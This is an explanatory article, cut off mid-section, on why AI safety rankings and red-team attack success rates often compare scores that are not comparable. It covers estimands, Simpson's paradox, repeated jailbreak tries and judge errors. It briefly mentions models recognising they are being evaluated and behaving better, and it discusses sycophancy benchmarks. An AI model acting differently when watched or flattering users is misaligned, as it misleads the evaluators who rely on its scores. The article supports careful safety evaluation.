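# When AI safety rankings compare systems that are not comparable

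## What does a safety ranking claim, and when are two scores comparable?

An AI safety ranking orders AI models, products or companies from safest to least safe. Universities, non-profit organisations and industry bodies publish these rankings, and buyers, journalists and officials rely on them because few could run the tests themselves. Each position is based on a score, which may be the share of harmful requests a model refused, the estimated price of getting past a product's defences, or the average of grades from a panel of experts. Whether a higher-ranked entry is safer depends on where the scores came from, and above all on whether the publisher measured the same thing for every entry.

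### Models, systems and companies

Some rankings compare models on benchmarks. A model is the trained network alone, without any surrounding software, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 models on five benchmarks and averaged the results. One of the five, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 plainly unsafe requests, such as asking for help making a bomb. Another, XSTest, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and a model loses marks for refusing to answer them.

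A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides which answers are safe. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, Kaiyom and colleagues used a rule that checked whether the model had picked the correct option. On the other four benchmarks, they averaged the scores from two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which were also among the 24 models being ranked.

Other rankings compare systems. A system is a model together with its scaffold, settings and safeguards, as tested or deployed. The scaffold is the software that lets the model act in steps, including its prompts, tools, memory and the division of work into sub-calls. A map-reduce scaffold, for instance, splits a task into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and merges the answers. Agent leaderboards rank systems by how well they carry out tasks with tools. Red-team rankings order them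 by how well they resist attack, often using the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which the judge decides that the attacker got the unwanted behaviour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable trick that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models with their safeguards in place, and the estimated costs differed by more than a hundredfold across the models.

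Scorecards rank the developers themselves. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including bug bounties, whistleblowing policies and the military use of AI. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of six domains, then averaged the six domain scores into one overall score. A score that combines several indicators is called a composite index. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of a maximum of 4.3, and Mistral came last with 0.33. One of the 37 indicators is HELM Safety, so a company's place depends in small part on a ranking of models.

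### What 81 against 76 can support

Suppose system A gives 81 safe answers out of 100 and system B gives 76. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that a reader might take from these scores. The descriptive claim is that A scored higher than B on these particular answers, which nobody can dispute. The inferential claim is that A would also score higher on new tests of the same kind. The evaluative claim is that A is safer, which holds only if the share of safe answers to such items is a reasonable proxy for safety.

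In this example, if each system faced its own random draw of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for the five-point gap runs from about −6 to +16, so the order could easily be due to chance.

Real leaderboards have the same trouble near the top. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests how well agents repair faults in real software. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) resampled its 500 tasks 5,000 times and re-ranked all 173 entries each time. The two entries that had tied for first place at 79.2% had a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of coming first, while the third-place entry had a 26.4% chance. Thirteen entries belonged in the leading tier because the tasks could not reliably distinguish them. The leader of a long list of noisy scores has probably had some luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimated that this raised the top score by 0.9 points.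 Seven of the 13 rises in the leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller than this estimate.

Each resample held only 268 tasks, which shuffles the order somewhat more than a fresh set of 500 would. But Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reached a similar result with a different method. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten entries in an earlier snapshot, giving each source of tasks equal weight and requiring a gap of at least two points that chance could not explain. Five pairs met this standard, but none did when the intervals were made wide enough to cover all 45 comparisons at once.

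Inferring "safer" from "ahead" is a different kind of step, and resampling cannot justify it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a tester who defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is exact and the count would be accurate, but the ranking would have nothing to do with safety. Actual benchmarks are far better than that, though they leave a good deal out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on a simple pass or fail rate. Such a rate counts a slightly rude reply the same as usable instructions for a weapon if the judge fails both. Publishers usually acknowledge such limits. Kaiyom and colleagues write that their benchmarks cannot designate any model as safe, and FAR.AI declines to treat a good result as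 a certificate. They still publish rankings, and most readers will conclude that the systems ranked higher are safer.

### The two-part condition

A score's estimand is the true quantity that the tester wants it to estimate. For an attack test, this is the probability that an attack succeeds, which has no definite value until the tester specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker pursues and in what proportions, and under what conditions the attacker works. If one tester counts a single attempt and another counts the best of several hundred, they have different estimands under the same name.

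Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, and both also apply to other safety scores. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that a comparison of the estimands (the quantities the scores are meant to measure) make sense as evidence for the claim at issue. The second, measurement validity, requires that the scores measure those estimands. Their example of an invalid measurement is an intelligence test given in a language that some of the children do not speak. The estimand may be the same for every child, but those children's scores partly reflect their command of the language.

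They illustrate a failure of coherence with a medical example, in which researchers compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. No competent medical journal would accept this comparison, however many patients took part. In an invented case, the two treatments are equally good, and 80% of the patients who begin a year survive it under either one. Two-year survival is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and three-year survival is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the new treatment appears to lead by 13 points. With 100 patients on each side, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about −1 to 26, and a careful reader might not be convinced. With 10,000 on each side, it runs from about 11 to 14, which makes the result much more persuasive but just as wrong.

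The general point fits on one line:

observed gap = real gap + mismatch between estimands + difference in measurement error + chance

A confidence interval describes only the last term. Adding test items shrinks that term but not the two before it. The formula also shows why scores can contain errors and still be comparable, provided the errors match. If a judge has the same error rates on both systems, the measured gap between them narrows, but their order stays the same as long as the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones.

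Taken literally, the condition is so strict that few published rankings would meet it. It is proposed as sufficient for a meaningful comparison, though comparable estimands are said to be necessary too. In practice, a mismatch can reverse the order of two systems only if it is about as large as the gap between their scores, so it is more likely to reorder neighbours on a list than the systems at either end. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a test of this with six models and 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, and the pairs that swapped were in the middle. Likewise, a fair amount of mismatch would not reverse a hundredfold difference in the cost of an attack.

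### Choosing what to rank

We need to know what a ranking ranks, such as a model alone or a model with a filter, before we can ask whether two estimands match. In *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, which covers models that are now old, Mistral Large 24.11 got the grade Fair by itself and Good with a moderation filter on its output, although the network was the same. The smaller Ministral 8B also went from Fair to Good with a filter. Fair means more than 1.5 times as many violating answers as a reference system, and Good means between half and 1.5 times as many.

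A company that buys a finished chatbot with the filter switched on should use the grade for the model with its filter. The grade without the filter is more useful to a regulator whose rules apply to model makers, because other firms will build on the model and some will leave the filter out. MLCommons lists bare models and AI systems separately on another of its results pages, and tells users to consider the grade for the configuration they use. The distinction also applies to current products. OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 describes an extra system-level measure that keeps graphic erotic content from reaching users, which a test of the model alone would miss.

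EU law also distinguishes models from systems, though not very sharply. Under recital 97 of the AI Act (*AI Act Documents*), a model becomes a system only when components such as a user interface are added. The European Commission applies the rules for both models and systems to AI agents, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found the boundary ambiguous across them. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface.

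Their cases show that the choice has consequences. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the data may well have stayed in the model.

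A row on an agent leaderboard describes a whole configuration, which Huang lists as the base model, scaffold, tools, permitted actions, prompts, stopping rule, judge and budget. To draw conclusions about the model alone, a tester needs to run each model in several scaffolds and several models in each scaffold. A company's grade describes any one product even less directly. Whether a developer protects whistleblowers is worth knowing, but a hospital cannot use a company's scorecard to choose between two chatbots.

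### Five places where a difference can hide

Once the object being scored is fixed, structural differences between entries can still go unnoticed in the test items, the marking, the scaffold, the system's own traits, or the way scores are combined.

A score depends on the mix of items in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks unevenly from 12 software projects. When Huang gave each project equal weight, using the same answers from the agents, one entry's score moved by 12 points, and the gap changed by at least two points in 31 of the 45 leading pairs. Items can also be too easy to separate the entries. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, a collection of hostile conversations, so very small differences determine most of the ranking.

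How systems are marked can change which one ranks first. On AgentRewardBench, a set of recorded runs by web agents, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts judged the runs, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

The same scaffold may lower one model's score and raise another's. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with a map-reduce scaffold than without one, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher on the same items.

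A system's own traits can affect its safety score, and capability is the obvious example. GPT-2, a model from 2019, cannot design a weapon, as Yu and colleagues point out, whereas GPT-5 has capabilities that make such output possible. A ranking that counts harmful answers would give GPT-2 credit for being unable to produce them. Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being evaluated, can also inflate a score if the model behaves better when it notices.

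Combining scores can hide differences even from a reader who has all the published grades. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the Chinese developer Z.ai ranks one place above Alibaba Cloud, with a score of 0.88 against 0.87. Yet Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five of the six domains and a higher one in the sixth, governance. Z.ai ranks higher because of differences in the underlying numbers that were lost when they were rounded to letter grades.

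## How can the safer system in every category rank lower overall?

A pooled safety score depends on both how safely a system responds to each kind of request and how many requests of each kind it received. When two systems received different mixtures, the one that is safer on every kind can get the lower score. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, credit Karl Pearson (1899) and Udny Yule (1903) with pointing it out first. They write that the paradox requires a variable that is overlooked by the analyst and unevenly distributed between the groups.

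### Two averages with different weights

Suppose testers sort requests into ordinary ones and adversarial ones, which somebody has written to get round a system's safeguards. System A responds safely to 98% of ordinary requests and 70% of adversarial ones. System B manages 95% and 60%, so A is safer on both. But A's testers made 80% of their requests adversarial, and B's testers made only 20% adversarial. The pooled scores are weighted averages:

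A: 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 70 = 75.6%

B: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88.0%

B leads by 12.4 points. Both sums are correct, but A's estimates its safety under mostly hostile use, while B's estimates its safety under mostly friendly use.

The usual fix is standardisation, which means recomputing every system's overall rate with the same mix of categories. If half the requests come from each category, A scores 84% and B scores 77.5%. A different shared mix could make A's lead as small as 3 points or as large as 10, but could not reverse it, because the overall lead is a weighted average of A's leads in the two categories, and both are positive.

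This guarantee fails when each system is safer in a different category. A third system, C, is safe on 95% of ordinary requests and 75% of adversarial ones, so it trails A by 3 points on ordinary requests and leads by 5 on adversarial ones. A ranks above C only if ordinary requests make up more than 62.5% of the mix. Someone then has to judge which mix resembles the intended use, because that can't be calculated from the scores.

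It is also possible to say how much of the 12.4-point gap comes from the mix. First take A's lead in each category and weight it by that category's average share across the two tests, which here is one half. This gives the within-category part:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = +6.5 points for A

Then take the difference in shares. Ordinary requests made up 60 points less of A's test than of B's. Averaged over the two systems, ordinary requests get a safe response 96.5% of the time and adversarial ones 65%, a difference of 31.5 points. The mix part is therefore:

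−0.6 × 31.5 = −18.9 points for A

The difference within categories and the difference due to category mix add up to −12.4. Averaging the two tests' category shares is a convention, and either test's mix could be the reference instead. With B's mix, the within-category part is +4.4 and the mix part is −16.8. With A's mix, they are +8.6 and −21.0. A is ahead within categories under all three choices.

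With two categories, the mix part is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in difficulty. A reversal requires this product to exceed the pooled gap, so a reader with incomplete data can quickly check whether one is possible. B led by 12.4 points and the categories differed in difficulty by 31.5 points, so B could be worse in both only if the shares differed by more than 12.4 ÷ 31.5, or about 39 percentage points. If the categories had differed in difficulty by only 10 points, B could not have had that lead while being worse in both, whatever the mix.

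### Kidney stones

The standard real example comes from a comparison of kidney stone treatments. Surgeons treated 350 patients with open surgery and 350 with a less invasive operation through a small puncture.

| | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

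Open surgery did better on both small and large stones, yet worse overall, because three quarters of its patients had large stones. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* points out that stone size had more to do with success than the choice of operation did. Treatment had a good result for 88% of small stones and 72% of large ones, a gap of 16 points, while the gap between the operations was 5 points. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reweights both treatments to the stone sizes of all 700 patients and finds a success rate of 83% for open surgery and 78% for the puncture, roughly the reverse of the original overall rates.

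The example illustrates the arithmetic better than it supports a medical conclusion. None of the three gaps in the table is large enough on its own to rule out chance at the usual 95% level, and the patients may have differed in ways other than stone size.

### A benchmark missing from one model's average

The same effect can occur in AI rankings without anyone choosing harder questions for one model. In Gringras's scaffold study, Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers 89.6% of the time without a scaffold, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 85.2% of the time. Opus's figure covers about 2,617 items from all four benchmarks: 800 from BBQ, 817 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), 500 on refusals, half of them from XSTest, and 500 on sycophancy. Gemini's figure leaves out sycophancy because the provider had served the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for those questions, and Gringras rightly discarded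 the answers. Gringras discloses this in the paper's methods and in a chart caption, but not in the table that lists the two rates.

Sycophancy was by far the hardest of the four benchmarks. Opus did best on it, with 49.0%, and Llama 4 did worst, with 11.0%. It makes up 19% of Opus's average and none of Gemini's. Opus's rate on the three benchmarks that both models took follows from the published numbers:

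(0.852 × 2,617 − 0.49 × 500) ÷ 2,117 ≈ 94%

On the shared benchmarks, Opus leads Gemini by about four points, although the published averages put it four points behind. Other figures in the paper support this. Opus scored 84.5% on the three multiple-choice benchmarks together. Without sycophancy, it scored 95.5% on the other two, BBQ and TruthfulQA, compared with Gemini's 93.5%. The remainder implies scores of roughly 88% for Opus and 77% for Gemini on the refusal questions.

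The last column below gives the same subtraction for all six models. The figures are accurate only to within a few tenths of a point because Gringras excluded some records.

| Model, without a scaffold | Published average | Sycophancy | Three shared benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | none | 89.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 49.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 42.5% | 80.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 32.2% | 82.5% |
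| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 78.6% |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | 11.0% | 80.2% |

Restricting the comparison to the shared benchmarks discards the hardest test, sycophancy. Llama 4, which did worst on that test, then rises from last place to near equality with GPT-5.2. Another approach is to keep all four benchmarks and calculate the sycophancy score Gemini would need to match Opus's 85.2% on the full set. That score is about 67%, which is 18 points above the best model tested, so a match is possible but unlikely.

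A missing benchmark does not fully explain every gap. When Gringras put the models in the map-reduce scaffold, Gemini led Opus by about 21 points overall and by about 12 on the benchmarks they shared.

### Where unequal mixes come from

A comparison can be missing individual responses as well as whole benchmarks. If the scoring software cannot find an answer in a response, the tester may count it as a failure or drop it. Dropping it changes the mix of items, which inflates the model's score if the model garbles its answers mostly on hard questions. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 14.7 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but by 10.7 when he left them out. In ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, Gemini's score fell by 1.6 points under the first rule and rose by 0.6 under the second.

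Red teams create unequal mixes of attacks by adapting to each system. If blunt requests fail against one system, a good attacker will move on to long, deceptive conversations, but may never need them against a weaker system. The stronger system therefore faces a larger share of hard attacks, and pooling all attempts into one attack success rate would make it look worse than it is.

Whether it matters that systems faced different attacks depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the tester wants to know how often a given set of attacks succeeds, every system should face that set. If the tester wants to know whether a determined attacker eventually gets through, adapting to the system is part of what the test measures, and the attackers' skill, time and budget should be the same for each system. Using a fixed set of attacks would be a mistake in the second case, because a system might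 resist those attacks but fail against a slight variation.

Incident counts are harder to correct because nobody assigns users to systems. Suppose one chatbot has 100 reported incidents in ten million conversations and another has 40 in one million. The second has fewer incidents but four times the rate. Even the rates are not comparable if the first chatbot mostly helps office workers with spreadsheets and the second mostly talks to lonely teenagers, because dividing by conversations adjusts for how much each chatbot is used but not for who uses it or what they use it for.

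Companies that tested self-driving cars with safety drivers in California had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles how far they drove and how often the automated system disengaged, meaning that it handed over control or the driver took over. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu drove about 108,000 miles with six disengagements, or one per 18,000 miles. Waymo drove about 1.45 million miles with 110 disengagements, or one per 13,000 miles, so it ranked below Baidu on miles per disengagement.

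Baidu's figure is based on only six events, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles, and easily includes Waymo's figure. More miles would narrow the interval but would not correct for differences in how difficult the companies' streets are or how quickly their drivers take over. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, a competitor that was testing in San Francisco, publicly objected in 2020 to using disengagements to measure readiness. He had an interest in the matter, but his objection is sound. A company could improve its figure by choosing quieter roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, and the longer wait would make testing more dangerous.

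### When equal mixes still hide harm

Giving every system the same mix prevents Simpson's paradox, but it does not make the pooled score informative. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to show less gender bias and then checked how other kinds of bias had changed. They used BBQ, in which half the questions are ambiguous. These questions describe two people but give no evidence about which of them did something, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other half supply the evidence, so the correct answer is one of the two people.

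Pooled over both halves, accuracy rose after training for every attribute in every model. On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, it fell in all three:

| Physical appearance | Pooled accuracy | Ambiguous questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% |

The pooled figures rose because the models improved more on the questions with evidence, where Mistral 7B went from 47.3% to 72.5%. A user might well welcome that trade in a reading test, but less so in a bias test, where a wrong answer to an ambiguous question means the model picked out a person without evidence.

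Paraschou and colleagues present this as a case of Simpson's paradox, which stretches the term. In *Simpson's Paradox*, Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) compare several formal definitions and settle on one in which both categories must show a difference in the same direction, while the pooled data show the opposite difference or none. Here the two categories change in opposite directions, and the pooled figure follows the larger change. The practical difference is that standardisation would not change the result, since BBQ already has equal numbers of each kind of question, so the harm is visible only if the results for the two halves are published separately.

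The size of the harm also depends on whether invalid replies are counted. Before training, Mistral 7B often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed, and the published accuracies cover only valid replies. If invalid replies are counted as wrong, the model's accuracy on ambiguous questions about appearance falls by about 7.6 points instead of 11.0, and its pooled accuracy rises by about 11 points instead of 6.5.

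### When splitting gives the wrong answer

Despite these cases, the total is sometimes a better guide than comparisons within categories. Suppose we send the same 1,000 risky requests to two systems and sort the conversations by length. System D ends 800 conversations after one reply, of which 99% are safe, and lets 200 continue, of which 50% are safe. System E ends 300 after one reply, all safely, and lets 700 continue, of which 60% are safe. E has the higher safety rate in both categories, but D is the better choice because it handled 892 of the same 1,000 requests safely, while E handled only 720.

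A reader cannot tell this case from the kidney stone case by the tables alone, because the two differ in the direction of cause and effect. Stone size was fixed before treatment and affected both which operation a patient got and how well it went. Here, the system partly determines how long a conversation lasts, and D is safer partly because it ends dangerous conversations early. Comparing only conversations of equal length removes that advantage.

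The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this distinction into a test called the back-door criterion. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then estimates the system's effect on safety by adjusting for a set of variables that meets two conditions. The set must block every path between system and outcome that begins with an arrow into the system, because these paths carry the influence of whatever decided which system got which requests. It must also exclude anything the system itself affects. The type of request usually passes if testers or users chose it beforehand. Conversation length, the system's tone and whether its filter was triggered all fail because the system affects them.

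Both tables could also be wrong under this criterion. If skilled attackers prefer one product and also write better attacks within each category, splitting by category solves only part of the problem, and the analyst also needs to know the attackers' skill.

Gringras's sycophancy test gives a real example of a category to avoid when adjusting a comparison. In the test, a user describes themselves and then asks for an opinion. Under map-reduce, the model writes sub-questions that sometimes repeat the user's politics, values or stated views. This happened on 50% of items for Opus and 26% for Llama 4, and both models were much more sycophantic when it did. Overall, Opus resisted on 32.2% of items and Llama 4 on 29.8%, a lead of 2.4 points. Standardising both to the average rate of repetition would widen that lead to almost 9 points. But the repetition is Opus's own behaviour in this scaffold,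 so the adjustment would discount behaviour that may have made its answers worse. Gringras warns against drawing causal conclusions from groups defined by the model's output.

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay argue that the right table can also depend on the question. Suppose the mixtures for systems A and B came from real customers, so that A's customers really do attract more attacks. An insurer forecasting next year's failures for each product should use the pooled rates, provided the customers stay the same. A hospital choosing a product for its own staff should use the category rates, weighted by the requests it expects. The insurer and the hospital would correctly rank the two products in opposite orders.

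The choice of table can decide the winner, so an analyst can abuse it by pooling results or by splitting them. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How to win without overtly cheating)* (Percus and Percus, 2018) describes a drug company whose product failed to beat a placebo in two separate trials. The company proposed pooling the trials, which would have put the drug ahead, and the regulator's panel refused. The paper also proves that, in principle, an analyst who is free to invent the categories can always split a comparison into two groups that both reverse the overall result.

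The earlier example of 81 safe answers out of 100 for one system and 76 for another shows how easy this is. The loser's advocate needs one group in which the loser has no failures and another in which the winner has no successes:

| | Higher scorer | Lower scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 81 of 90 (90%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Group 2 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Total | 81 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

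Nobody would believe a split this crude, but less extreme ones also work, and an advocate can find a plausible label for the groups afterwards. Significance tests offer little protection. Suppose two hospitals treat 1,000 patients each, and the first cures 90% while the second cures 80%. Percus and Percus calculate that a well-chosen split could put the second hospital ahead in both groups by nearly five standard deviations.

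Naming the categories before the test removes most of this freedom. Giving every system the same items removes the rest, as long as the categories depend only on the items and the score includes every response. Each category then contains the same items for every system, so the systems have the same mix of categories, and one that leads in every category must lead overall. This fails if the categories depend on the responses, as they did with conversation length, because the same request can then fall into different categories for different systems.

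## Do the same questions and the same marking treat every model alike?

Even when every system answers the same questions, the scores may measure different things, because testers may count successes differently for each system and a judge may misread one system's answers more often than another's.

### One try or the best of 392

Testers who report attack success rates differ over how many attempts they allow at each harmful goal. With a single attempt, the estimand is the chance that one try succeeds. If testers make many attempts and count the goal when any of them works, the estimand is the chance of at least one success. When each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

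1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 1% and K = 392, the same system would score 1% on the first measure and 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, on the second.

The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported that their attack method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method collected 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the one that looked most like a success. The established method collected only one response per request. Part of the 58-point gap may be a real advantage, but we can't tell how much from the published rates, because they estimate different quantities and so fail the test of conceptual coherence. A fairer comparison would have allowed both methods 392 responses.

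That example compares two attacks on one model, but the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system F always complies with 30% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while system G has a 2% chance of complying with any request on each try. With one try per request, F scores 30% and G scores 2%, so G is safer against somebody who asks only once. With 392 tries, F still scores 30% but G scores more than 99.9%, which makes F safer against somebody who keeps asking.

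So nobody can convert a one-try average into a many-try rate without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests from two Llama 2 models. The one-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the settings made the responses more varied. Many requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one, which was often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

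Extra tries can raise the success rate even when no attack method is used. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods with 160 requests. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, they reported a success rate of 31% for the plain requests with one response each, and 88% for the best attack method with about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests again, collected 50 responses to each, and got 83%. Their judge was not identical to the one Chu and colleagues used, so the five-point difference means little, but the number of tries could account for most of the best method's apparent advantage on this model.

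Allowing many tries also pushes scores together near the top of the scale. A system with a 5% chance of failure per try is five times as easy to attack as one with a 1% chance, but after 392 tries they score about 100% and 98%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a related point about evidence. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against the system being tested, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeds against 90% of both kinds, its failure leaves those odds unchanged. A report that gave only the 90% success rate against unsafe systems would not distinguish the two attacks.

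Testers also use the same name for rates that differ in other ways. Suppose they have ten variants of an attack, each working on a different tenth of the requests. The rate is 100% if they count a request as a success whenever any variant works, but 10% if they report the best single variant. Chouldechova and colleagues found both kinds of rate in the literature under the name "Top-1". Some testers also tune an attack on the same requests they use to score it, while others score it on fresh requests.

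Studies also differ on what counts as a success on a single try. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce published rates. One reason, they write, is that some studies count any response without an explicit refusal as a success, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require that the response achieve the harmful aim. A model that tends to agree and then write something useless would do badly by the first standard and well by the last.

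### Identical items can favour one model

Chu and colleagues' 160 requests also include items that can penalise good behaviour. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were ordinary questions, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, clearly not break it for two, and be borderline for the other seven. On items like these, a model that refuses everything ranks above one that refuses only the harmful requests.

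Attack prompts can also be harder for a model to resist if they were developed against it. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight openly downloadable models, first without attacks and then with them. To keep the comparison fair, they meant to exclude any model that had helped create the attacks. After the run, they discovered that one of the eight, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped generate the prompts for one attack. They had also used it, along with two other models, to choose the attacks' settings.

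They calculated that dropping the affected attack, one of eleven in the results, would lower Qwen's rate of harmful responses by less than ten points and leave its grade unchanged. The calculation doesn't cover the choice of settings, which could have made the other attacks harder for Qwen too.

### How judge errors turn a tie into a ranking

Now suppose that the items are fair and every system gets the same number of tries. The score still depends on the judge, who can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be the true attack success probability, here for one try. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that the judge wrongly flags as successes. A fraction α of the attempts succeed and the judge flags TPR of them. The remaining 1 − α fail and the judge flags FPR of those. The expected score is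 therefore:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, both with α = 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
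| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. Its overall accuracy is the same for both models, but its mistakes lower A's score and raise B's. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, B's true attack success probability would have to fall from 50% to about 27% to match A's score of 0.46.

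False positives matter most when systems are already fairly safe, because nearly all their responses are harmless. Suppose system A gives harmful responses 3% of the time and system B only 1%. The judge flags 90% of the harmful responses from both systems, but it also wrongly flags 2% of A's harmless responses and 5% of B's. A's measured harmful rate is 4.6% and B's is 5.9%, so B ranks as less safe even though it gives a third as many harmful responses.

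Chouldechova and colleagues collect several signs that judges do treat models differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who tested attacks on leading models in 2024, noticed that their judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake that was rare with other models. Other researchers have found that language models favour their own output when they act as judges. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' results, a change of judge also reversed the order of two older models:

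| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

These are attack success rates, so Haiku looks safer under the first judge and Sonnet under the second. At least one of the judges must have been badly wrong about at least one model, but we cannot tell which from the scores alone. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* found mostly stable rankings, which is consistent with this disagreement because its main analysis varied only the judge's instructions and always used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

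Random mistakes are much less of a problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark that adapts safety tests to different countries, flipped the judge's labels at random 1,000 times, at rates based on observed disagreements. The new model rankings stayed close to the original, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias, which separated A from B.

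Even a judge with the same error rates for every system can distort a grade. Suppose a system gives harmful responses 4% of the time and the MLCommons reference system does so 1% of the time. The ratio is 4, which earns the lowest grade, Poor. If the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones for both systems, the measured rates become 8.4% and 5.9%. The ratio falls to about 1.4, and the system moves up two grades to Good. The systems are still ranked correctly, but a buyer would badly underestimate the difference between them.

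Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and the mistakes are independent, a system that never produces anything harmful would have an attack success rate of 98% over 392 tries. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower that figure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which the attack method with the highest apparent success rate came last after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

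### Correcting the scores with human labels

If we know the judge's error rates, we can undo their effect on the average score. Rearranging the equation for the expected rate gives:

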